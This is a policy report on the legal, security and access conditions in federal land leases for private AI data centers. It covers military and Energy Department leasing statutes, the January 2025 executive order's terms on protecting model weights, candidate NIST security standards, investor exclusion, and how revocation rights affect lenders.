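# Security and access conditions on private AI data centers leased on US federal land

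## What a federal land lease for an AI data center is

An artificial intelligence (AI) data center is one or more buildings full of specialized computers that train and run AI models. Since January 2025, the US government has invited private companies to build these centers on federal land, which it leases to them for decades. The company pays for the buildings, the computers and often a power plant, operates the site, and clears the land when the lease ends. The latest invitation came from the Army in November 2026. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists nine bases in nine states, all offered on 25-year leases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027.

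A lease can set conditions that go well beyond rent. An agency can ask the company to protect the AI models at the site from theft, exclude certain investors, let officials test the models, or give the government priority for power. Agencies' requests have changed considerably since the first offer, and it is harder to find out what companies have agreed to.

### Who holds the land, and why firms want it

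The land belongs to three departments. The Defense Department has spare land on military bases. The Energy Department has its national laboratories and former nuclear weapons sites, such as the closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The Interior Department manages open public land, much of it in the West. According to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*, President Trump directed all three in the summer of 2025 to find sites and lease them competitively to projects of 100 megawatts or more, roughly the demand of 100,000 households. Interior has had a smaller role than the other two. President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), set aside Defense and Energy land for data centers and sought Interior land for the power plants that would supply them.

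The military uses enhanced-use leases, which are long leases of land that it underuses but wants to keep. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the lessee pays at least the lease's fair market value, as appraised, in cash or in goods and services (in-kind consideration). When the U.S. Army (2026) offered land at four installations in January, it wanted the lessee to design, finance, build, own, run and eventually decommission the data center.

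Federal land attracts firms partly because some sites already have infrastructure. Paducah has transmission capacity, water infrastructure and fiber-optic connections, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Federal land also puts a project beyond some local rules, which matters to firms because many people oppose data centers near them. Cook cites an August 2026 poll in which about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offers land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, states that local zoning does not apply to federal property inside the city limits.

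National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) describes mixed results in 2025 despite these advantages. Comparable private sites were available, and developers seemed wary of leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security rules. The article suggests that local hostility to data centers has since made bases more appealing, but notes that building on federal property does not prevent opposition. A firm with an equally good private site can refuse a federal lease over any condition it dislikes.

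### Lease, right of way, permit, contract

One site may need several legal instruments, and the government's power to make demands differs from one to the next.

A lease gives the lessee possession of land for a term of years. Because the government still owns the land, it can set most of the conditions an owner might want, within the limits of the leasing statute. At Oak Ridge, the lessee may not sublet or transfer the lease without the Energy Department's written approval. Officials may enter at reasonable times, and at any hour in an emergency. When the lease ends, the lessee must remove what it built and restore the ground, unless the department chooses to keep the buildings without paying for them. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspection and restoration duties are typically more limited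 in private ground leases, in which a tenant leases bare land and builds on it.

A right of way is narrower than a lease because it lets the holder use land for only one stated purpose, commonly a road or a power line. The government can enforce that limit and check the design. Easements work in much the same way. The Energy Department plans separate easements at Oak Ridge for the electricity, gas, water and communications companies, and will sign them only after reviewing the drawings. Those companies don't control what runs on the servers, so an easement is poorly suited to rules about AI models.

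A permit is official approval for an activity that the law restricts, and it conveys no land. The agency that issues it can require little beyond compliance with that law. A lessee at Oak Ridge who wants a nuclear reactor, for instance, needs either a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or an authorization from the Energy Department, in addition to the lease.

The government's information security requirements are most developed in procurement contracts, where it is the customer. Doran and colleagues list physical and digital security controls, incident reporting, rules on handling data, and audit rights. One such control is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Defense Department's scheme for checking contractors' networks. A firm that gives the government incomplete or inaccurate information risks liability under the False Claims Act or exclusion from federal work.

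Under an enhanced-use lease, by contrast, the base is "the landlord, not the customer", in the words of the National Law Review. That distinction is becoming less clear. According to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), the leases in the Army's November 2026 offer will include the same certification scheme, although the Army promises to buy nothing from the projects. The scheme is meant to protect government information, so it does not necessarily protect a commercial AI model, which the government does not own.

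### The chain of parties

The lessee is often not an AI company. At Paducah, the government picked the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management to develop and operate the campus, while the utility NextEra Energy will build and own the power plant. WTOP News reported at the time that Brookfield was still in talks with companies that might use the space (*Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data*, 2026), so the Energy Department chose its lessee before it was publicly known whose models would run there.

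Other sites look similar. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* names Carlyle, also an investment firm, for Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The chosen firm at the Energy Department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina is Amentum, an engineering contractor. Its consortium includes DC BLOX, which builds and runs data centers for other businesses, including hyperscalers (very large cloud companies).

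A lease usually involves four parties. An agency leases land to a lessee, which builds the data center and rents space or finished computing capacity to a tenant, typically a cloud company. The cloud company sells computing to an AI company, which supplies the model. One company can fill more than one of these roles, since an AI company could rent directly from the lessee or even sign the lease itself. Data centers on private land follow the same pattern. BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center* describes a developer that will own and operate a campus for a cloud provider it has not named, and that provider's customers are one step further removed from the developer.

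A contract binds only the parties who sign it. If the lessee promises an agency that models at the site will meet a security standard and they do not, the agency can pursue the lessee, but not an AI company two contracts away that never made the promise. The standard remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the lessee to put the same condition in its contracts with tenants and contractors, who must then do the same in theirs. If any contract between the lessee and the AI company omits the condition, the AI company is not bound by it.

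Agencies have some leverage over subtenants. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department has the right to refuse a sublease, so it could withhold approval until the subtenant accepts its terms. But a customer that buys computing by the hour occupies no land and arguably needs no sublease, so this power may not apply to the company whose model is at stake.

The January 2025 order had the same problem. It called for the owners and operators of these data centers to sign an agreement on testing the models there. But the Federal Register text defined the private parties with such duties as firms that contract with the Defense or Energy Departments, and it allowed one firm to own a site and another to run it. An investment firm can promise to help with tests but has no model to provide. Guards, fences and locked server rooms, however, protect a tenant's equipment whether or not the tenant has signed anything.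 How far the conditions apply to AI companies in practice is still disputed.

### Model weights and why their theft worries governments

Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. A large model has billions of weights or more, stored as data in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. A data center that only serves a finished model to customers must also hold its weights, so security matters there as well as at what the January 2025 order called a frontier AI data center, one able to develop models that match or surpass the state of the art.

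A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an enormous investment without paying for the training. The original developer cannot recall the copy, monitor its use, or enforce the restrictions it places on its own customers. Governments are concerned about who the thief might be. One reason the January 2025 order gave for building AI in the United States was to help keep adversaries from gaining powerful future systems and using them against the country's military and national security. It therefore called for better cyber, supply-chain and physical security wherever powerful AI is developed, stored or used.

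### The kinds of condition

Security conditions cover the protection of facilities, hardware, data and model weights, and can be loose or exact. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reports that, for its January 2026 offer, the Army asked bidders to propose their own plan against cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. In November the Army ranked the data centers it would like to see, putting first those isolated and hardened enough for Top Secret work.

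Limits on foreign investment are also security conditions, meant to keep out people who could gain access through ownership. Holland & Knight reports that bidders in the Army's November round must be US-organized companies with majority domestic ownership and control, and that the Army will review every proposal for undue foreign influence. The Oak Ridge solicitation bars "entities of concern" and requires transparency about foreign connections.

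An access condition gives the government use of the models or computing power at a site, or the right to test them. One example is the testing agreement in the January 2025 order, which named the AI Safety Institute as the government's partner. The institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* states that the Army will gain computing power in exchange for land at Fort Bliss and Dugway. The Army's own announcement is less specific. It says the projects will "enhance computational capability for the warfighter", and the terms were still to be negotiated. In a request for lease proposals reproduced by GovernmentContracts.us, the Air Force kept the option to buy AI data center services but accepted no obligation to do so.

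A priority-use clause puts government work ahead of other customers' work, for example in a national emergency. The closest clauses in the military solicitations cover electricity and give the government no priority for computing. The U.S. Air Force required the first right of refusal on any power that a lessee generates on site. Under the Army's November offer, the lessee must supply the base with power within one hour of a grid outage, for at least 14 days, as part of the rent.

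Termination conditions set out when the government can end the lease. They help it enforce all the other conditions, because an agency that cannot credibly evict a lessee has less leverage over it. The government can revoke a military lease at will unless the service secretary waives that right. Lenders dislike such terms because the asset that secures their loan could disappear, but the Army has said it will generally reject financing that restricts its right to terminate. The Oak Ridge solicitation leaves the grounds for termination to the lease. How much a lessee would lose in an eviction depends on what it could take away. Brookfield estimates that 30 percent of the $100 billion for Paducah will go into construction and the rest into equipment such as chips and servers, so most of the investment would be movable.

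### From executive order to signed lease

The documents that contain these conditions do not carry equal weight, and a condition in one may be missing from the next.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It does not bind companies, and a later order can cancel it, as one did in July 2025 to the order issued that January. A solicitation is an agency's public invitation to bid that sets out proposed terms. These terms are provisional. The Energy Department revised its Oak Ridge solicitation two weeks after publishing it, warned that its list of lease requirements was not exhaustive, and attached an appendix of "Possible Mandatory Clauses".

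Selection comes next, but it does not grant a lease. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that when the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum, it stressed that this was not a lease award and that any agreement depended on negotiations and on safety, security and other reviews. The Army likewise gave Carlyle and CyrusOne a period of exclusive negotiation. The Air Force calls a winning bidder a "potential lessee".

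Some agencies also publish a sample lease with the solicitation. The U.S. Army's *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease ("EUL") Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026), a June offer for power plants only, included one, along with a sample agreement on business terms. The more bidders can negotiate a sample lease, the less it shows about the final terms. In the November round, bidders cannot negotiate the sample's substantive terms, and winners sign a binding term sheet before the lease, so the eventual leases should stay close to the published text.

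Only the signed lease creates duties that the government can enforce against the lessee, and signed leases are rarely public. Announcements tend to list the partners, megawatts and jobs. The Energy Department's release on Paducah omits the rent, security terms and grounds for termination. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* noted that the Fort Bliss and Dugway deals were not final and that their key terms had not been announced.

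## The leasing laws in place before 2025

The laws behind these leases were written long before anyone proposed an AI data center on a military base. The main military leasing statute dates from 1956, and although more than 30 later acts have amended it, it still doesn't mention AI or computing power. An agency that wants a lessee to protect model weights or let officials test models must fit that requirement into general wording about terms and rent. The Energy Department leases land under separate, looser statutes.

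### Which land, and for how long

10 U.S.C. 2667, the U.S. Code section on leasing military property, lets the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force lease their own departments' land, and the Secretary of Defense lease land held by defense agencies. The secretary must control the land, the department must not currently need it, and it must not be "excess property", the legal term for property an agency no longer needs at all.

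According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress deleted the second test in 2000, which let the services lease property they still needed, and restored it in 2008. The phrase "not for the time needed" suits a short lease better than one that runs into the 2050s, because few officials can know what a base will need in 30 years.

A lease may run for five years at most, unless the secretary determines that a longer one will promote the national defense or be in the public interest, in which case the section sets no upper limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases* gives 5 to 55 years as an example range for enhanced-use leases, and Doran and colleagues found that recent Army solicitations allow up to 50 years. In 2022 Congress ordered guidance on when a term over 25 years is appropriate. The leases in the Army's November 2026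 offer run for 25 years, so they do not exceed that threshold.

Most security conditions rest on one phrase in the first subsection, which lets the secretary lease land "upon such terms as the Secretary concerned considers will promote the national defense" or serve the public interest. The phrase is broad enough to allow a ban on certain investors, a required cybersecurity certificate or a right to test models. But it doesn't require any of these conditions, and a secretary who leases land for an AI data center without setting terms on model weights breaks no rule in the section.

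The section itself has only one security requirement, which dates from 2018 and concerns buildings. Leases must let the lessee build to commercial standards, in a way that provides "force protection safeguards" suited to the activity and the location. Force protection means guarding people and facilities against attack, so it covers fences and blast-resistant walls but not rules on who may copy a file.

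### Can a lessee pay rent in computing power?

The secretary determines the fair market value that sets the minimum rent, and the section lists nine forms of in-kind payment. Five concern upkeep, property services, the construction of new facilities and the repair or removal of old industrial equipment. The other four are more relevant to a data center, but none mentions computing explicitly.

The catch-all category of in-kind payment fits computing best. It lets a lessee provide "other services relating to activities that will occur on the leased property" that the secretary considers appropriate. Running computations for the Army in a data center on Army land seems to meet that description easily. The clause fits computing power from the lessee's other data centers less well, because those computations would not happen on the leased property. The secretary may accept in-kind payment at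 any property under the department's control, so servers on leased land in Utah could do work for a base in Virginia.

A second possibility is the clause on facilities for the secretary's use. A lessee could set aside a locked hall in the data center, and "facilities" can probably be read to include the servers installed there. The clause on utility services is a weaker basis, as its drafters evidently meant power and similar supplies. The clause on new "industrial plant equipment" requires the lessee to transfer title to the government, so the military would own chips that quickly become outdated.

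So the current list can probably cover computing power, though its drafters did not plan for it. The Defense Department's *Standing Authority for Conveyance and Leaseback of Real Property*, a proposal in a 2026 legislative package, would let the military services sell land and rent it back for up to 50 years. The buyer could pay with "any service, supply, resource, support, system, or infrastructure" related to the department's needs, and the department's explanation names AI data centers among the purposes. This much wider wording would clearly allow payment in computing power for land sales, but it would not change the list for leases.

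A lease also may not commit the department to annual payments above $500,000, whether to rent back part of the property or for anything else. That sum buys very little computing at the scale of these projects, which makes in-kind payment more important. The military can take computing power as rent or buy it under a separate procurement contract, but it cannot write a large purchase commitment into the lease. A priority-use clause that only gives the government first call on capacity, with the right to decline the price, would not obviously breach the limit.

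A military service that wants computing from a lease has good reason to ask for it in kind instead of taking cash rent. Cash rent goes into a special Treasury account, and the U.S. Code lets the services spend it only on repairing, building and leasing facilities, paying for utilities and property maintenance, and covering the costs of managing leases. Computing is not on that list. At least half of the money must stay available for the base whose lease produced it.

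CoStar reports that the Army prefers in-kind payment, possibly including computing power, and that analysts find the resulting income harder to predict and value. An agency that accepts such payment has to value it to determine whether the lease meets the legal minimum. If the agency credits the lessee with a fixed price per hour of computing for 25 years and the market price falls, the government receives less than the market value it was owed.

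### Competition and notice to Congress

A secretary must choose the lessee by competition if the lease lasts more than a year or is worth more than $100,000, and any data center lease will exceed both thresholds. The secretary can skip competition, however, after finding that the lease serves a public interest and that competition is unobtainable or incompatible with that interest. In principle, an agency could use this exception to pick a firm for its security record, but it would then have to defend the choice without rival bids to show what the land was worth.

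Congress also gets advance notice. Under section 2662 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Chapter 159*, a military service that plans to lease out property with a market rent above $750,000 a year must report to the House and Senate armed services committees before it publishes a solicitation and again before it signs the lease. After each report it must wait 14 days, counted from the first of a month. The first report covers the length of the lease, the legal authority and why the land is not excess. The second describes the payment, including any in-kind consideration, and how the service chose the lessee.

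The committees would therefore learn of computing power if the lessee owed it as rent, but they might not learn of a duty to protect model weights, because neither list of contents includes security terms. The section also does not require the service to publish the reports, which is one reason outsiders know so little about signed leases.

### Recent amendments

Congress has mostly amended the section by adding forms of rent. In 2017 it required that utility services provided as rent give priority to keeping bases supplied when the commercial grid fails. The Army's 2026 demand for 14 days of backup power follows from that amendment. In December 2024 the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 made changes that suit an old ammunition plant more than a data center. It added three forms of payment in industrial equipment and let lessees pay by repairing property unrelated to the leased site.

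The next year's act seems to have left section 2667 unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) summarizes selected provisions on military construction and housing, and none of them amends that section. One does repeal a broader physical security requirement, under which the Defense Department had to assess how vulnerable its bases are to terrorist attack and develop construction standards to match.

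*House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes a June 2026 House amendment from Representative Cory Mills that would bar data center leases on Defense land unless the company agrees to use no equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An Army official objected that it would drive companies away from secure federal land. The objection has some force, because so much of the world's electronics contains Chinese parts. Banning every such component goes much further than, for example, banning Chinese servers.

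The House Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text of another amendment that month, on access, which would call for a determination that a data center poses no risk to national defense. The determination would cover, among other things, whether commercial customers will use the computing capacity, which military programs will use it, and what the contract provides if the data center fails to deliver its in-kind rent. Either amendment would write into statute part of what section 2667 leaves to the secretary.

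### The Energy Department's powers

According to Doran and colleagues, the Energy Department draws on two laws to lease land, the Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act. The first allows the department to sell, lease or otherwise dispose of land the government originally acquired for atomic energy purposes. This suits the department's holdings, since sites such as Oak Ridge and Savannah River began as part of the nuclear weapons program.

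The second law has a narrower leasing provision, 42 U.S.C. 7256 (*Contracts, leases, etc., with public agencies and private organizations and persons*). It covers only land at a facility that the department is closing or reconfiguring, and the department must not need the land when it signs the lease. The closed enrichment plant at Paducah fits easily, but a spare parcel at a working laboratory is harder to fit unless "reconfigured" is read broadly. The provision also covers only "acquired" property, meaning land the government bought or otherwise obtained, rather than land that has always been part of the public domain.

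These leases may run for at most ten years, with an exception. That is twice the military's starting limit but still far too short for a data center with its own power plant. A lease of several decades has to use the exception or rely on the Atomic Energy Act. The section that authorizes these leases also gives the department a general power to make contracts and leases to support its functions. Under the U.S. Code, that power is effective only to the extent that Congress has provided for it in advance in appropriations acts.

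The Energy Department has at least as much freedom as the military to set lease conditions. The secretary may set whatever terms he considers appropriate "to promote national security or the public interest". Military leases must be revocable at any time, but the law giving the secretary this power contains no equivalent rule. The department decides when it may end a lease and can negotiate the grounds, which helps explain why its Oak Ridge solicitation could leave those grounds to be set in the lease.

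Doran and colleagues note that the department must also weigh its own mission needs, land use plans, environmental conditions and the interests of local communities and tribes before offering land. They suspect the whole process may be too slow for firms that want to build quickly.

### Enhanced-use leasing before AI

For decades the services made mostly small leases. Government Executive's *Defense officials hesitant to use expanded lease authority* (2002) describes space rented to banks, credit unions and schools, and reports just over $32 million in income from leases and other partnerships for 1999 to 2001. Congress had widened the leasing power in 2000, when it added the list of in-kind payments, but the services barely used the wider power.

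The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked into the reasons. Its 2002 report on the wider power, *Defense Infrastructure*, found that the services had issued policy memoranda that mostly repeated the Pentagon's general aim of cutting costs, with no measurable savings goals and no criteria to help base commanders pick promising properties. The Army had a developer for one project but was still negotiating how much the developer would pay and how much of that would be in kind.

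Use of section 2667 grew, though mainly for ordinary leases. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* review of land use powers found that the services used it 744 times in fiscal 2005 to 2007, more than any other such power, typically for short, traditional leases. In GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2011), the services described a few long, complex leases that could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars of in-kind services, and GAO warned in the subtitle that the program "requires management attention". GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2012) examined enhanced-use leases across several agencies and concluded that better cost reporting would help officials judge whether the leases were worth it. Weak cost reporting matters more for data centers because 25 years of computing power is much harder to value than a hotel or an office park.

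Two arrangements in section 2667 are closer to the present conditions on AI data centers than most enhanced-use leases are. One is the Navy's leasing of research ships to universities. The Navy can renew these leases without competition and charge no rent, because it expects to benefit from the research and training. To qualify, the university must maintain the ship and use it only for federally supported research, unless the Navy approves another use. The government therefore receives a service instead of money and controls who else may use the ship.

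The other arrangement covers banks on military bases. A bank can renew its lease without a new competition as long as it has an operating agreement with the base commander, and the renewed lease ends if that agreement ends. An agency could similarly make a data center lease depend on a separate security agreement. That would help with the problem of the long contract chain, because the lessee would have a strong reason to make its tenants comply, but it would also make the lease riskier to lend against.

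### Revocation and the lender

The secretary can grant a military lease for more than five years, or give up the power to revoke one at will, only after determining that doing so will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. A firm wants a long term so that it can repay its loans from decades of rent, but the length of the term means much less if the government can end the lease at any time.

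A lender on private land can usually take the property if the borrower fails to pay. On a base the government owns the land, so the lender's security is the lease and the equipment. Even a small chance that the lease will be revoked can therefore make a loan much more expensive. As an invented example, suppose a bank would accept 6 percent interest if the lease could not be revoked, but sees a 2 percent chance of revocation each year. If revocation would wipe out the loan, the bank needs a rate *r* at which 0.98 × (1 + *r*) = 1.06, or about 8.2 percent. On a $1 billion loan, that adds roughly $22 million in interest in the first year. If the bank could recover half the loan by selling the servers, the rate would be about 7.1 percent.

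A lease that the government can cancel at will is worth less to a bidder, which lowers its fair market value and therefore the minimum rent. The firm also has less money to spend on security or on computing power for the government.

The neighboring section 2668 of the U.S. Code lets the military services terminate an easement only if the holder breaks its terms, stops using it for two years or abandons it. A secretary could also replace the at-will clause in a data center lease with a similar list that includes a breach of the security conditions. Lenders can accept such grounds more easily because the borrower has some control over whether they arise.

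But termination for cause works only if the lease defines the cause clearly. An official who can revoke a lease at any time does not have to prove that the lessee protected model weights badly, but one who can terminate only for a breach does, possibly in court. The government's case is weak if the lease requires only "appropriate" security. Leases that better protect lenders against termination therefore need more exact security conditions.

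Lenders will also ask for time to fix a breach of the lease, especially one by a tenant they have never dealt with, and for the right to bring in a new lessee if the first one fails. Both requests conflict with security. A 60-day delay is reasonable for unpaid rent but far too long for a leak of model weights. A replacement lessee could have owners whom the agency would have rejected in the original competition, so the agency will want to approve any transfer.

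A secretary who gives up the power to revoke a lease also gives it up for later secretaries. Restoring that power after the lease is signed would require the lessee's consent or a new law, and the lease may last through several administrations with different views on what an AI data center should have to protect.

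## January 2025: security conditions in the Biden order

Section 2667 lets a secretary lease land for an AI data center without any terms on model weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025 directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to include such terms. Its security provisions covered what a firm had to submit with its bid, what its lease had to contain, and what later regulations on computing hardware would add, but almost all of them let the secretaries require less.

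### What applicants had to submit

Section 4(e) required the two departments to hold competitions for the land. Each applicant had to submit a plan proposing "lab-security measures" and rules on which people and materials could enter. The order defines lab-security measures broadly, as steps against unauthorized access and against physical, cyber or other threats to a data center's operation and the integrity of the information inside it. A plan therefore had to address sabotage of a training run as well as theft. A separate plan had to describe the AI training the applicant intended to do at the site, which would have given officials some idea of how valuable the weights there would be to a thief.

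Section 4(g)(iv) made an applicant's proposed safety and security measures, and its ability to carry them out, one of sixteen criteria for choosing winners. The criteria also applied to the applicant's named partners, so a property developer could have gained credit by bringing in an AI company with an experienced security team. But the order set no minimum standard and did not rank the criteria, which also included financing, labor standards and water use. An agency could therefore have chosen a bidder with a mediocre security plan and excellent financing.

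Another criterion, in section 4(g)(vi), favored plans to commercialize or deploy what the applicant developed at the site, and it explicitly mentioned model weights. The two criteria are compatible because a company can sell access to a model without handing over its weights, but wide deployment usually puts copies on more servers. An applicant that planned to license its weights to other companies might have gained on this criterion and lost on the other.

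The competitions had to open by March 31, 2025 and close within 30 days. The order set no date for choosing the leases' security standards, so applicants might have had to write their security plans without knowing the standards.

### The clause on model weights

Section 4(h)(iv), the central security term, directed the secretaries to write leases or contracts that "require adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security". The standards had to protect facilities, equipment, systems, data and "other property, including AI model weights", that were "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored" at the site or in the course of work there.

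Those verbs cover most of a model's development and use. A company that trains a model at the site develops the weights there. One that trains elsewhere and only runs the model at the site still uses and stores them. A startup that downloads a published model and adapts it has acquired and modified weights. The clause has no exception for models whose weights are public. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) excluded such models on the grounds that securing one copy has no value once anyone can download another. Read literally, the clause would have required a lessee to secure weights that anyone could download, although the chosen standards could have exempted them.

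It is less clear what the clause required once weights left the site. If an AI company trained a model on an Army base and then copied it to commercial data centers around the world, the copies would still be weights that the company "developed" at the site, so the duty to protect them would arguably still apply. A narrower duty, covering only weights on the site or in use for work there, would be much easier for an agency to enforce, since it can inspect its own land but probably not a data center abroad. The narrower duty would also protect much less because, as RAND points out, a thief can steal a model from an otherwise secure company if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

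The clause also does not specify who must follow the standards. Neighboring terms impose duties on the firms that contract with the two departments, but this one only requires lease terms that bring about adherence to them. An agency could have satisfied this requirement with a flow-down clause that bound the AI company, or with a promise from the lessee alone.

The Secretary of Commerce had to identify the standards, acting through the directors of NIST and its AI Safety Institute and consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, whose departments owned the land, and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary had to choose "available" standards that reflected NIST's guidelines under Executive Order 14028 on federal cybersecurity (2021) and Executive Order 14110 on AI (2023). The AI Safety Institute also had to write new security guidelines for training and operating frontier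 AI, which suggests that the drafters did not expect existing documents to be enough.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, six days after Biden signed the order on data centers, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation did not in itself withdraw the guidelines NIST had already published, but it removed one of the main mandates for the institute's work on AI security.

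### Which standards were available

One candidate, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), dealt with weights directly. It extended NIST's general advice on secure software to AI, as the 2023 order had instructed. It recommends, for example, that developers keep model weights in the same kind of secure storage as source code. An operator following this advice would have had to control and record access to the weights during development. The document does not cover deployment or operation, however, so it would have done little for a data center that only runs finished models.

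The document is also hard to turn into a lease term. Booth and colleagues call it "not a checklist to follow" and tell organizations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility when deciding which practices to adopt. A lessee could have rejected many practices as too expensive and still plausibly claimed to adhere to the guidelines. They also suggest that the companies involved agree on who is responsible for each practice and how each company will show that it has complied, which is more useful for a site with several parties.

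A second NIST document, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was still a draft. NIST (2025) released a new version on January 15, the day after Biden signed the order, and accepted comments until March 15. The guidelines are voluntary and written mainly for AI developers, but they also recommend that companies providing computing power use physical and cyber protections for model weights, and check with developers that these are proportionate to the risk. That advice suits a lessee that owns the servers but not the model.

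NIST's older standards were more exact. SP 800-53 lists security controls for federal information systems, including a set for "high-impact" systems, where a breach would do the most damage. That set would have required an operator to screen staff, control entry to the building, vet suppliers and monitor its network. SP 800-171 is a shorter list for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors builds on it. A lease would have had to extend SP 800-171 explicitly to a commercial model's weights. Commerce could also have considered two private standards that many data centers already used. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an outside auditor certifies a company's system for managing security risks, and under SOC 2, an auditor reports on its security controls.

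The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared these older standards and found that none was written for AI training. Conventional data center security relies heavily on inspecting the traffic that enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between the AI chips inside, at speeds that can make inspection impractical. The servers also contain small management processors that let staff control them remotely, and an attacker who takes over this management system can spread through the whole cluster. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are portable copies of the unfinished model that allow a run to resume after a failure. The foundation found that existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough.

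An operator could therefore have passed a respected audit in 2025 while leaving months of checkpoints poorly guarded. The foundation examined the simplest case, a data center with one owner and one tenant, used only to train models. Sites where a lessee rents space to several companies would be harder to secure. The foundation recommends starting from the high-impact set of controls in SP 800-53 and adding controls for AI. This was also an option in January 2025, but someone would first have had to write the AI controls.

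### Reports on investors, and the power to exclude them

Section 4(h)(vi) required lessees to report who was financing the project, as far as officials needed this to evaluate national security risks. The requirement covered funding for building, owning or operating the data center and its power supply, and for developing, operating or using the AI models running there. It therefore extended to an AI company's venture investors and perhaps even to the backers of its customers.

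The order set no minimum stake for reporting. Investment firms like those now leading projects on federal land manage money for pension funds, insurers and sometimes foreign governments, so reporting every source of capital could have produced very long lists. The departments could have set a threshold under the order's phrase "as appropriate". AI companies' finances are also usually private, so a lessee could have reported on a tenant's finances only if their contract required the tenant to disclose them.

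Lessees also had to limit the involvement of any person, or any person's capital, where the Secretary of Defense or Energy considered this appropriate on national security grounds. The term names no countries and does not single out foreign investors, so it could also have applied to American ones. It sets no criteria and provides no appeal. This would have let officials act on intelligence they could not disclose, but investors could not have known in advance whether they would be acceptable. A lessee might have had to replace a major backer during construction.

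In one respect this was the strongest security term in the order, because a secretary could have used it as soon as a lease was in force, without waiting for anyone to choose a technical standard.

### Rules for hardware

Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue rules with "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware at frontier AI sites on Defense Department land, and required annual reviews of the rules after that. The Secretary of Energy had to impose substantively the same requirements on Energy Department land, as far as the law allowed. Hardware security matters because a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can compute with them, so someone who tampers with the chip may be able to copy weights that are encrypted everywhere else.

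The rules had to include "appropriate high-impact level standards" from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. FedRAMP's high level draws on the high-impact controls in SP 800-53 and is meant for the government's most sensitive unclassified data. This was the only benchmark named in the order's security terms, and it was loose. The Defense Department could choose which of the standards were "appropriate", and the order did not require lessees to obtain FedRAMP approval. FedRAMP also assesses a whole cloud service, including its software, staff and procedures, so the department would have had to work out which parts applied to hardware.

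The regulations also had to provide for penalties "consistent with applicable authorities". An executive order cannot create a new fine unless a statute authorizes it, so the most likely penalties were those already available to a landlord, such as claiming damages or ending the lease.

Section 4(i) appears to cite the wrong provision. It describes the hardware rules as building on requirements under section 4(g)(iv), which only lists a criterion for selecting winners. The security standards are in 4(h)(iv). The order's clause on costs has the same kind of error, citing (g)(ii) for the clean power requirement in (h)(ii). The drafters probably moved the list of lease terms from (g) to (h) and missed these two references. A court would likely have understood what they meant, but a lessee contesting a penalty could have raised the error.

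### How binding were the terms?

The order bound agencies, not companies, so the force of these terms depended on what the secretaries had to put in a lease. Section 4(h) directed them to require the terms "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities", and only where this did not conflict with national security or the public interest.

The secretaries could have omitted very little on the basis of the words about authority, because both departments have broad leasing powers. The rest of the qualifier gave them more freedom, since a secretary who feared that strict standards would drive away every bidder could have decided that leaving them out better served national defense. Even so, the order used the word "shall", so omitting the terms would have departed from the president's default. The requirement for security plans in section 4(e) was weaker because it applied only to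 the extent that the secretaries agreed it served the national interest.

A larger weakness was that the order set no security level for model weights. Commerce could have chosen anything from Booth and colleagues' flexible advice to the full high-impact control set, and compliance costs would have varied so much that bidders couldn't have priced them. Leaving the standard open did allow the government to raise it as attackers improved, and the order's drafters expected the guidelines to change. But the wording of a lease signed in 2025 would have determined whether the company had to meet the standards of 2035, and lenders would have had good reason to resist an open-ended promise.

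The clause on weights also did not require audits or reports of thefts. A department could have added both requirements to a lease. Without them, it might never have learned of a breach.

### A comparison with RAND's security levels

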